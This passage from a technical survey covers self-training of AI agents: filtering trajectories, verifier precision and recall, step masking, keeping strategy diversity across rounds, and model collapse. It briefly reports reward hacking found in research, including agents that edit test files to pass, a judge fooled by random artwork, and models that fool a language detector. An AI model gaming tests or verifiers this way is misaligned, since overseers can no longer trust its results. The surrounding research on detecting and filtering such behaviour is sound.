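Training starts with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A generator makes new tasks by changing details such as times, quantities and file names in AndroidWorld's task templates, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. Three rounds raised the success rate on AndroidWorld from 37% to 73%. The data for the first round came from Qwen3-VL models of several sizes, so the early progress came partly from distillation.

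The second stage takes a group of attempts at the same task and compares each failed attempt with the shortest successful one. It looks for *fork points*, where both attempts reached the same screen but their next actions led to different screens. In one task, where the agent has to guide an X through a maze, the failed attempt pressed "right" at step 12 and hit a wall, while the successful one pressed "down". The training example consists of the failed attempt's history up to that point, followed by the successful attempt's reasoning and action as the correction.

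This stage raised the success rate from 73.2% to 81.0%, while GRPO and PPO, another standard reinforcement learning method, levelled off at about 76% from the same starting point. This stage also produced larger gains than either method on the ten tasks where the agent had been weakest.

The agent's score of 81.0% is just above the 80.0% reported for people, but the agent was trained on variants of the benchmark's tasks. The score therefore shows how well it handles new versions of familiar tasks, and Lin and colleagues did not test it on any other benchmark. The comparison with GRPO and PPO is more informative because all three methods started from the same model.

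The method finds fork points by matching screenshots, which Lin and colleagues call a strong but imperfect guide. An animation or a blinking cursor can make identical situations look different. Treating different situations as identical could do more damage. For example, a phone's home screen may look the same before and after the agent has changed a setting, so the successful attempt's next action could be wrong for the failed one. The method also needs at least one success in each group, so on hard tasks the second stage depends on the first to make success common enough.

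## Deciding which trajectories to keep

An agent trained on the runs that a filter accepts learns to meet that filter's criterion. If the filter accepts every program that compiles, the agent learns to write programs that compile, and it gets better at the task only to the extent that such programs are also more likely to solve it.

### Precision and recall

Besides its precision (the share of accepted runs that are correct), a filter has a *recall*, the share of correct runs that it accepts. Suppose a check accepts 90% of correct runs and 5% of wrong ones, and an agent makes 1,000 attempts:

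| Agent's success rate | Correct runs accepted | Wrong runs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

Recall is 90% in every row, but precision collapses as successes become rare. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1-s)\,f},$$

where $s$ is the agent's success rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of wrong runs that the filter accepts. After an exact round on the accepted runs, the agent's true success rate on those tasks would equal the precision. Training therefore helps only if $r$ is larger than $f$.

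*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for a check that never rejects a correct answer, and notes that drawing more samples doesn't change the expected precision. But with more samples, the rare wrong solutions that pass the check are more likely to enter the data. If the agent can't solve a task, a hundred attempts at $f = 5\%$ yield about five accepted runs, all wrong.

### Four kinds of check

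An *execution check* runs the agent's code and looks for errors. It takes little compute and its result is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the code runs. *Hidden tests*, which the agent can't see while it works, check what the code does in the cases they cover. An agent can sometimes pass them by cheating, so developers add simple rules. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), for instance, drops every run that exceeds the step limit, changes no code, or edits a test file.

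A *judging model* reads the work and gives a verdict. In *SWE-World* (2026), a learned model replaces the tests, so developers don't have to set up a working environment for each project. Good judges are hard to train. When *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) rewarded a code judge only for correct verdicts, the judge's reward rose, but its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. It had apparently learned to guess "wrong", since 85% of the training programs were wrong. In another experiment, an extra penalty for accepting bad programs raised precision on hard problems from 77.8% to 81.0% but lowered recall from 76.7% to 62.9%.

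In *self-judgement*, the model that produced a trajectory also judges it. This requires nothing beyond the model itself, but a model that made an error because of a false belief will probably accept the error for the same reason.

### What precision is worth

The most careful measurements come from Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. In their first task, an agent writes a complete video game for the Godot engine from a one-paragraph brief. The benchmark's official judge, a model that looks at the running game, was easy to fool. Replacing coloured rectangles with artwork multiplied the judge's art score by 1.8, even when the artwork was random and the code hadn't changed. They therefore used an execution check, which accepts a game only if the engine launches it without errors in parsing or loading its files.

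The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 reference games, then ran three rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight candidates per training brief. They added up to two clean candidates per brief to the training set, then retrained from the original model. They tested the trained model on 25 briefs from four genres it had never trained on.

| Rounds completed | Candidates that launch cleanly | Briefs with a clean launch in 32 tries | Candidates that launch and fit the brief |
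|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 84% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 88% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 100% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 100% | 14.4% |

The last column comes from a judging model that played no part in training. Both kinds of success rose, but clean launches, which the filter tested for, rose more than launches of games that also did what the brief asked. The share of launched games that fitted their brief fell from about 57% at the start to 34% at the end. In the third round, clean launches rose by 11 points, while games that also fitted the brief rose by 2.

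Zhou and colleagues then repeated the first round with a looser check, which opens the project and quits but doesn't count an unreadable script as a failure. It accepted 887 of 888 candidates, of which only 73 launched cleanly. They filled the same 67 places in the training set with games that passed this check, and 54 of them were broken. The trained model's games launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, which erased the first round's gain. The formula predicts this, because a filter that accepts nearly everything barely changes the policy. Filling the places with copies of the reference games lowered the rate to 5.6%. With just eight clean games of its own, the model reached 11.3%.

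A second set of experiments used introductory programming problems, where a candidate counts as correct if it passes every hidden test. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 20.4% on 470 new problems. The researchers fixed the number of training programs at 1,300, varied only how many of them were correct, and averaged the results over 23 training runs.

| Correct share of the training programs | Gain in points | Gain if exactly proportional |
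|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain very nearly equals the precision times the gain from clean data. But a model trained on 708 correct programs scored 1.27 points higher than one trained on the same 708 plus 236 wrong ones. This suggests that wrong programs do harm beyond taking the place of correct ones, and that it is better to delete them than to keep them.

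More sampling did not make up for a loose check either. With the strict check, drawing 32 candidates per problem instead of 8 added 1.62 points, even though the final training sets were the same size. With a looser check that accepted programs passing at least half the tests but not all, the extra candidates added 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The strict check with 8 candidates beat the looser one with 32 by 1.78 points.

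*What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026) found something similar in image generators. A student model trained on 1,000 images from a teacher, and verifying those images raised the student's score by 5.7 points. Verification helped more where there were more errors to remove. The gain was 8.0 points on counting objects, where the teacher was right 80.5% of the time, and 3.4 points on placing them, where it was right 90.3% of the time.

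### When missed successes are cheap

Filters also reject some good runs by mistake, but this had no clear effect on the model's score in the programming experiments. Zhou and colleagues drew 48 candidates per problem and discarded three quarters of the correct ones. After training on the same number of programs as before, the model's score changed by −0.03 points (95% interval −0.74 to +0.63). Replacing a quarter of the training programs with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.58 points.

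This is because correct solutions to one problem are largely interchangeable, so it matters little which ones the model trains on. But every problem in this experiment kept its full number of training examples, and hard tasks soon fall short of theirs as recall drops. If an agent makes eight attempts at a task that it solves 5% of the time, lowering recall from 100% to 25% cuts the chance of accepting any correct run from 34% to about 10%, so the task is usually missing from the data. With 48 attempts, the same change in recall cuts that chance from 91% to 45%.

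The experiment also removed the same share of correct programs from every problem, whereas a real check may reject correct runs of one particular kind. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case in reinforcement learning, using a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Training was slow at first. It then recovered because one model learned to answer in Chinese and another learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. A fine-tuning filter with this fault would keep only the non-English answers, and the agent would learn their language along with their solutions.

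In reinforcement learning, missed successes do more harm. Fine-tuning leaves out a wrongly rejected run, but methods such as GRPO train the agent away from it. Zhou and colleagues compared the two errors under GRPO, each at a rate of 25%. On the true tests, the model's own attempts during training scored 0.608 when the verifier missed successes and 0.629 when it accepted failures, compared with 0.696 for a perfect verifier. On new problems, the difference between the two errors was too uncertain to show which was worse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also leaves open which error is worse for reinforcement learning. A small judging model with high recall but lower precision gave worse training rewards than a larger one, but each was run only once, so the effects of the two errors can't be separated.

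So the rule that precision matters and recall hardly does applies to supervised training with enough correct runs to fill the quota. Even then, the strict launch check accepted only one candidate in twelve at first, so each accepted game required generating twelve candidates on average. The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters. At 8 billion, three rounds raised clean launches from 3.5% to 17.0%, and at 4 billion, one round raised them from 2.0% to 4.2%. All the models wrote each program in a single pass, so the experiments don't cover long agent runs that contain bad steps.

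### Filtering without the right answer

Many tasks have neither tests nor a known answer. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, gave Qwen3 models questions in mathematics, science and programming with the answers removed. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and then judged them in three stages:

1. It read only the solution, guessed what question it answered, and compared the guess with the real question.
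2. It looked for wrong facts, arithmetic errors and faulty logic.
3. It worked out its own solution and decided whether the candidate was completely correct.

The model went through each stage five times, and a solution had to pass all fifteen judgements. If the judgements were independent, a correct solution with a 95% chance of passing each one would be kept 46% of the time, and a wrong solution with a 60% chance would be kept about once in 2,000 times. But one model's judgements are far from independent, so a solution based on a mistaken belief can pass all fifteen. Lee and Liang don't report what share of the accepted solutions was correct.

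They fine-tuned the model on the first accepted solution to each question. The gains below are in points, averaged over two benchmarks per subject.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

Asking the 4B model only whether each solution was correct, also five times, gave a gain of 4.9 points in mathematics instead of 8.4, which suggests that the separate questions help. But the difference depends heavily on one score. With the full check, the model reached 69.3% on the 2026 AIME competition, while no other combination of sample size and number of votes exceeded 64.0%.

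The filter mattered most in programming. Training the 4B model on unfiltered solutions lowered its two programming scores by 2.1 and 1.1 points, although it raised the model's scores in mathematics and science. Both programming scores still fell with a light filter that used four solutions per question and one vote per stage.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple had just found the opposite in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026). They sampled one solution per problem from each model on about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned the model on its own solutions without checking whether any were correct. They removed only empty answers and single-line stubs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, and the other five models improved by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

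An agent should learn nothing from its own unfiltered runs if they follow the model's ordinary distribution, but these samples did not. The researchers drew them at a *temperature* $T$, which makes each token's probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p is its original probability. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. The researchers also truncated the distribution, so that only the most likely tokens could be sampled at each step. Truncation is also a filter, but it acts on individual tokens, without regard to correctness.

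Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a *lock*, such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right, but many wrong ones still have some probability. At a *fork*, such as the first line of a function, several continuations could work. Raising the temperature gives more variety at forks but also more errors at locks. Truncated sampling at a high temperature removes the wrong tokens at locks and makes the probabilities of the good options at forks more even, and fine-tuning builds both changes into the model. In a small simulation, training raised the probability of the right token at a lock from 75% to 94.8%, which increases the chance of getting three locks in a row right from 42% to 85%.

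Adjusting the temperature of the original 30B model moved its score only between 41.3% and 43.5%, so the training did something that decoding could not. The lock-and-fork account fits this main result well, but a stress test is more puzzling. When the researchers sampled at temperature 2 without truncation, 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, yet the model fine-tuned on them still reached 48.1%. By their own theory, fitting such samples exactly only changes the temperature, which decoding alone could reproduce. They picked 48.1% as the best score from 100 combinations of checkpoint and temperature, though 62 of those combinations beat the original model.

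The closest comparison between the two studies is between their 4-billion-parameter reasoning models, both trained on unfiltered code:

| | Lee and Liang | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
| Sampling temperature | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Tokens available at each point | Likeliest 95% of probability | Likeliest 95%, at most 20 tokens |
| Training examples processed | 256,000 | 9,600 |
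| Peak learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |
| Change on LiveCodeBench v5 and v6 | −2.1 and −1.1 | +3.5 and +3.3 |

The first model trained for far longer, with larger updates, on samples drawn at a lower temperature. Any of these differences could make helpful training harmful, and nobody has varied them one at a time. The two results also don't rule out that a filter might have improved Apple's models further. Apple's method can make small models worse at some tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 7.5 points on LiveCodeBench but fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands.

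### Unfiltered runs of a whole agent

Leaving out the filter can be disastrous when agent runs are long. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) built tasks from chains of related changes to public software projects, and GLM-4.6 attempted them. The same model compared each patch with the developers' own and scored it from 0 to 1, without running the code. It could send back comments for up to three revisions. Only runs that scored at least 0.8 went into the training set. To test the filter, the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 runs with and without it.

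| Benchmark | Before training | Unfiltered runs | Filtered runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

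The filter prevented a collapse, but there is little evidence that the agent learned much from the filtered runs. SciCode accounts for the whole rise in the average. On the other four benchmarks together, the model trained on filtered runs did slightly worse than the untrained one.

The collapse from 61% to 9% on SWE-bench is also much larger than wrong patches alone would explain. In Zhou and colleagues' programming experiments, training only on wrong self-written programs left the success rate unchanged, though it lowered the share of problems solved in eight tries by 3.2 points. It seems more likely that the SWE-bench agent learned a habit that would make it fail almost any task, such as stopping early or never submitting a patch. If so, even crude rules for excluding incomplete runs might have prevented much of the drop.

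### Keeping the good steps of a failed run

A verdict on the whole run throws away the good steps of failures and keeps the bad steps of successes. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, filter single steps instead. A critic model labels each step of a failed run, and the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t w_{i,t}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i),$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is 0 for a step that the critic considers harmful and 1 for any other. The harmful step stays in the context, as the student's own steps did when a teacher took over partway. Successful runs keep a weight of 1 throughout.

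The runs came from a teacher model stronger than the student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, working on software bugs. In the public collection, 61% of the runs had failed. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 5,000 failed runs for $660.

| Training data | Solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, all steps | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
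| The same, with harmful steps masked in the successes too | 29.4% |

The gain over training on successes alone is 1.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). The masked set was twice as large and was not compared with a set of 10,000 successes, so the result supports using failures that would otherwise be discarded, but not choosing them over more successes.

On 444 hand-labelled steps, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and only 60% of the steps it called harmful really were. Its mistakes may explain why masking the successful runs backfired, since each wrongly masked step removes an example from a run that worked, and those runs contain less harm to prevent. The student learned a surprising amount even from raw failures. Training on 5,000 failed runs alone, with no masking, raised its score to about 28.5%, presumably because it mostly needed to learn how to use the tools and move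 around a project.

A simpler method masks any step that triggers an error message. *Let It Flow* (2025) removes the loss from every turn whose tool call failed. *SWE-Lego* (2026) finds failed steps by searching the terminal output for errors and masks them too, but it exempts errors from reproducing a bug or running tests, which good engineers cause on purpose. It reports a gain of over two points. Neither rule would mask a step that deletes the wrong file, because the deletion produces no error.

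An agent can also learn from its attempts without imitating the actions. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the agent attempts a task, reads the available test feedback and writes an explanation of what went right or wrong. The loss covers only the explanation, so failed runs don't need to be filtered out. Qwen3.5-4B went from 44.2% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified after 20 updates, compared with 48.0% for GRPO after 40. On two tasks where 64 attempts had all failed, training on each task alone brought success rates of 1.75% and 3.29%. The main experiment still depended on tests, because the researchers had used them to choose problems that the model solved only some of the time.

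### Choosing a filter and auditing it

For supervised training, these results suggest the following procedure.

1. **Remove broken runs first.** Drop those that hit a limit, submit nothing or touch the tests. This costs almost nothing.
2. **Run the result if it can run.** Prefer hidden tests to a launch check, since the agent will improve mainly at whatever the check measures. If nothing can run, have a judging model compare the result with a known answer. Use self-judgement only when there is no answer to compare with, and train a second model on unfiltered runs to see whether the filter earns its cost.
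3. **Set the bar high and sample more to fill the quota.** Accept only runs that pass every test. Count how many tasks still have an accepted run, and if hard tasks are disappearing, make more attempts at those before lowering the bar.
4. **Read accepted runs by hand, hard tasks separately from easy ones.** An overall precision of 95% can hide 15% on the hardest tasks. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen runs turn out to be wrong, the true precision is probably between 83% and 94%. Sixty runs without an error still allow an error rate of up to about 5%. Look for cheating as well as mistakes, but don't expect to find traits that leave no visible mark in the text.
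5. **Read some rejected runs too.** A few good ones among them are no cause for concern unless they have something in common, such as a language, a coding style or an unusual approach that the filter would train out of the agent.
6. **Mask bad steps last.** Start with tool errors. Before paying for a critic model, label a few hundred steps by hand and measure how many harmful ones it finds and how often it is wrong.

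## Repeating the loop without narrowing the agent

After the first round, the agent attempting the tasks has already been trained on behaviour that the filter accepted. It produces that behaviour more often, so the behaviour fills more of the next dataset. As this continues, success rates usually rise, but variety often falls. This limits later rounds, because the filter can only select among behaviours that the agent still produces.

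### How equally good strategies disappear

Suppose an agent can fix a certain kind of bug with two strategies that both always pass the tests, and it uses one 70% of the time and the other 30%. A round that exactly fit unlimited successful runs would leave those odds unchanged, but real datasets are finite. If the developers keep four successful runs per task, all four use the common strategy with probability $0.7^4 \approx 24\%$. An agent that fits those four runs exactly will never use the rarer strategy on that task again, so it can't relearn it from its own runs in later rounds.

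The table follows this agent when each round trains only on four new runs per task.

| Rounds completed | Tasks with only the common strategy left | Tasks with only the rarer one left | Tasks with both left | Chance that two attempts at a task differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 1 | 24% | 1% | 75% | 32% |
| 3 | 48% | 10% | 42% | 18% |
| 5 | 58% | 18% | 24% | 10% |

Averaged over all tasks, the common strategy's share stays at 70% throughout. Chance removes variety within each task, and the common strategy is more likely to survive. Geneticists call this process drift when it happens in small populations. The usual account, that common strategies become more common because they are copied more often, is therefore only partly right.

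A real model shares its parameters across tasks, so these accidents partly cancel out, but a systematic bias does not. Sampling at a temperature below 1, for example, favours likely tokens, so common strategies become more common with each round. At a temperature of 0.8, if the choice of strategy depends on a single token, the common strategy's share rises from 70% to 74% after one round and 93% after five.

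### Self-Evolved Imitation Learning

Ye, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-evolved Imitation Learning in Simulated World*, built a training loop with several sources of variety for robot arms. They trained a policy on one to eight expert demonstrations per task and let it attempt the tasks in a simulator. Each round, they added its successful attempts to the expert demonstrations and retrained the policy on the combined set.

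Some of the attempts came from an averaged copy of the model, whose parameters follow

$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the model's own parameters at training step $t$. The copy acts slightly differently from the model and needs no training of its own. The simulator also shifted each object a little before every attempt.

On ten long manipulation tasks with eight demonstrations each, the policy started at 63.4% success. Four rounds of training on its own successes raised this to 67.4%, and adding the averaged copy's runs gave 67.2%. Ye and colleagues explain that the two models took different actions in identical scenes, which gave the policy contradictory targets. Shifting the objects raised success to 73.4% without the averaged copy and 74.6% with it, so most of the benefit came from new situations.

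The researchers then chose which successes to keep using a selector, a small network trained on the expert demonstrations to identify a run's task from its first image and sequence of actions. They kept the runs it classified with the least confidence, which are the ones least like the expert's. This brought the final score to 75.4%. In a separate one-round comparison, the least expert-like runs gave 72.7%, the most expert-like 72.0% and a random choice 70.8%. Each score comes from 500 test attempts and has a standard error of about two points, so the evidence for the selector is weak.

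The same caution applies to their experiment on round size, which used shifted objects but not the averaged copy or the selector.

| Attempts per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| 20 | 67.8% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 73.2% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 70.6% | 72.4% | 71.4% | – | – |
| 100 | 72.1% | 71.7% | – | – | – |

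Ye and colleagues call 10 attempts per round ineffective because the gains per round were marginal, and they attribute the drop at 100 to overfitting to one large batch. But that drop amounts to two test attempts out of 500, and the policy with 10 attempts per round was still improving when the experiment ended. Comparing equal totals is more informative. A total of 100 attempts gave 72.1% in one round, 72.4% in two and 74.2% in five. We would expect this if a better policy collects better data, though the differences are within the noise.

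### SPEAR

Self-imitation can also run alongside reinforcement learning, as in the game-playing agents of Oh and colleagues. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried this with language-model agents in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* and found that plain replay of past successes caused a collapse in the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. Early in training the agent had few successes to replay, so it overfitted to them and stopped exploring before it had learned to use its tools.

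Their method, SPEAR, phases self-imitation in gradually. It maximises

$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma(t)\,J_{\text{SIL}}, \qquad \gamma(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right) \text{ for } t \le T,$$

with $\gamma = 1$ after step $T$. The first term is the ordinary GRPO objective on fresh runs. The second applies the same objective to stored runs:

$$J_{\text{SIL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \mathbf{1}\big(\hat A_j > 0 \text{ and } \tilde A_j > 0\big)\,J_j(\tilde A_j)\right], \qquad \tilde A_j = R_j - \text{median}(\text{recent average rewards}).$$

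Here $J_j$ is the GRPO objective for run $j$, $R_j$ is the run's reward, and $\hat A_j$ is its original advantage, which is positive if the run scored higher than the other attempts at its task. A run is used only while its reward also exceeds the agent's recent typical reward, so old successes drop out as the agent improves. With $T = 200$, the self-imitation weight is 0.15 at step 50, 0.5 at step 100 and 1 from step 200.

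A bonus for using tools follows the opposite schedule, fading from full strength to zero. Without the bonus, a model with a code interpreter stopped writing code after its first errors, but with a permanent bonus it called the interpreter so often that it ran out of room to answer. SPEAR also excludes from the self-imitation loss some of the tokens whose probability rises most closely with the advantage, because reinforcing those tokens reduces entropy fastest.

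The figures below are success rates in per cent for two Qwen2.5 models.

| Training | ALFWorld 1.5B | WebShop 1.5B | ALFWorld 7B | WebShop 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| With self-imitation | 77.3 | 74.2 | 90.6 | 83.4 |
| With self-imitation and tool bonus | 88.9 | 77.5 | 85.2 | 84.6 |

The 90.6 for the 7B model on ALFWorld, which makes the tool bonus look harmful, is probably a copying error. All seven ALFWorld figures that Qin, Tan and colleagues give for self-imitation with that model are identical to those for a 1.5B model trained with another algorithm. When they started from a GRPO baseline with several established refinements, SPEAR's gains at 7B shrank to 1.4 points on ALFWorld and 4.3 on WebShop. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, SPEAR raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 54.0% to 60.1%. Self-imitation without the tool bonus slightly lowered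 AIME 2024 scores in all four settings tested.

### Strategically Diverse Sampling

Entropy counts randomness token by token, and an agent can vary its wording a great deal while solving every problem the same way. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, therefore make the model choose different approaches before it writes any solutions. They compare two ways of doing this:

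- In *Verbalized Sampling*, the model lists several approaches with an estimated probability for each.
- In *GROOT*, the model draws a tree of the decisions that the problem involves, such as which algorithm to use and then which data structure, and picks several different paths through it.

The researchers then put each approach into a separate prompt as a hidden instruction, and the model writes a full solution as if it had thought of the approach itself. They discard solutions that mention the instruction and fine-tune the model on the rest, paired with the original prompt. STaR's rationalization also removes the hint before training.

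The training problems were programming problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four attempts at each of 1,833 such problems, independent sampling solved 42 and GROOT solved 155. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B models were then tested on equally hard problems from two other benchmarks. The test results are given as *coverage at k*, also written pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ attempts.

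| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 4 independent attempts | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 64 independent attempts at temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Correct solutions from 4 GROOT attempts | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| Correct solutions from 4 Verbalized Sampling attempts | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
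| Only the incorrect solutions from 4 Verbalized Sampling attempts | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Sixty-four independent attempts at a high temperature gave only about half the coverage of four planned ones. Using a much larger teacher didn't make up the difference either. In a comparison that allowed longer answers, Verbalized Sampling by the 4B model led to a pass@64 of 22.8%, compared with 13.4% for independent solutions from a 235-billion-parameter teacher.

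In the programming experiments of Zhou and colleagues, adding wrong programs to the reference solutions surprisingly raised the success rate by 2.1 points, provided the programs passed at least half the tests. When the wrong programs only needed valid syntax, the success rate didn't change and coverage fell. One possible explanation for the gain from GROOT and Verbalized Sampling is that the hidden instruction makes the model practise approaches it would rarely choose, which helps even when the program contains a bug. With both sampling methods, correct solutions still gave better results than incorrect ones.

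The advantage partly remained after reinforcement learning, when pass@64 was 18.0% for the model that started from GROOT, 16.0% for Verbalized Sampling and 10.9% for independent sampling. With Nvidia's Nemotron model, though, reinforcement learning brought every starting point to about the same level, and varied data only sped this up. Gurung and colleagues ran a single round of self-training, so it is unknown whether the variety would last through several.

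### New ability or more reliable old ability

A loop can raise an agent's success rate without enabling it to solve any new tasks. The standard way to check for this is to measure coverage at large $k$, the fraction of tasks the agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. An agent that solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For large $k$ this is close to 1 even when $p$ is small, so coverage measures how many tasks the agent can solve at all.

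Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks 20% of the time and the other half 3% of the time. Training raises the 20% to 60% and lowers the 3% to 0.5%. Success on a single attempt rises from 11.5% to about 30%, but coverage at 64 attempts (the share of tasks solved at least once) falls from 93% to 64%.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) found this pattern in a small, clean setting. A 4-billion-parameter model sees two examples of a text transformation, such as a name before and after reformatting, and writes a program that must also work on hidden examples. An interpreter checks the programs exactly, and no stronger model takes part. Strozzi calls the outcome *compounding* if gains accelerate or if the trained model, at its usual number of attempts, exceeds the starting model's coverage at large $k$, and *amplification* otherwise.

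| | Easy tasks, pass@8 | Easy tasks, pass@64 | Hard tasks, pass@8 | Hard tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts per task, the starting model outperformed the trained models in all four training runs, on both sets of tasks. Gains also slowed on the easy tasks, where the first round added an average of 7.2 points to pass@8 and the second added 1.9. The training data became more varied even as the model narrowed, with the number of different working programs per solved task rising from 2.79 to 4.05. Developers who checked only the data for variety would have missed the narrowing.

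Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, asked how closely a model trained on its own judgements can match one trained on true answers. Gemma 3 4B wrote eight solutions to each of a set of puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and judged each solution sixteen times. It was then trained with direct preference optimisation, which differs from cloning because it raises the probability of an accepted answer relative to a rejected one.

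Over three self-judged rounds, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and then 44.1%, while coverage at 32 stayed between 77.4% and 78.8%. The model became more reliable at puzzles it could already solve, without the loss of coverage that Strozzi found. One round with true answers reached 46.6%, which was higher than the result of all three self-judged rounds. When a round with true answers followed two self-judged ones, accuracy reached 52.6%.

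Poor judgement explains much of the gap. In a sample of 100 solutions, the untrained model accepted 26 of the 50 correct ones and 21 of the 50 wrong ones. After one round of training, it accepted 31 correct and 9 wrong solutions, so the filter improved along with the agent, but later gains still shrank. The gap nearly closed in one case, when Gemma 3 12B revised its solutions using its own written feedback and reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training on true answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger models can rely more on their own feedback, but the largest model they trained had 12 billion parameters.

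There is a similar dispute about reinforcement learning. Strozzi cites Yue and colleagues, who found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat the original model when given few attempts but lose to it when given many. Strozzi also cites the ProRL study, in which a model trained for much longer solved problems that the original model never solved. Strozzi warns that a success rate of zero can be misleading, because some categories of task that showed no successes in samples of three to five tasks were 5% to 38% solvable in larger samples.

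Coverage can also rise in a self-imitation loop, as it did in the game-generation experiments. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, on four briefs where the starting model had failed 32 times, one attempt by the trained model was worth 25 to 35 attempts by the starting model. This suggests that training made the model more reliable rather than giving it a wholly new ability. The broken games all failed because their scripts were unreadable. That kind of fault can occur in any task, so learning to avoid it on solved tasks also helps on unsolved ones. Self-training probably narrows an agent more when each task needs a different idea.

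The distinction matters little to a user who makes one attempt, because raising a success rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5 is a large improvement even if it counts as amplification. It matters more when a program can make many attempts and check each one, because the untrained agent may then solve more tasks than the trained one.

### Model collapse and accumulated data

In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on the output of earlier models without a filter for correctness. These models undergo *model collapse*, in which rare cases disappear first, and after enough generations the output no longer resembles the original data.

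The simplest version is a model that estimates one number, the mean of a population with variance $\sigma^2$, from $n$ samples. If each generation draws $n$ samples from the previous model and discards all earlier data, it inherits the previous model's error and adds its own. After $k$ generations the variance of the error is $k\sigma^2/n$, which grows without limit. If each generation adds its samples to the earlier data instead, generation $j$ contributes only $1/j$ of the pool, and the variance becomes

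$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{j^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues made this reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They proved a similar bound for linear regression and found that accumulating data also prevented collapse in language models.

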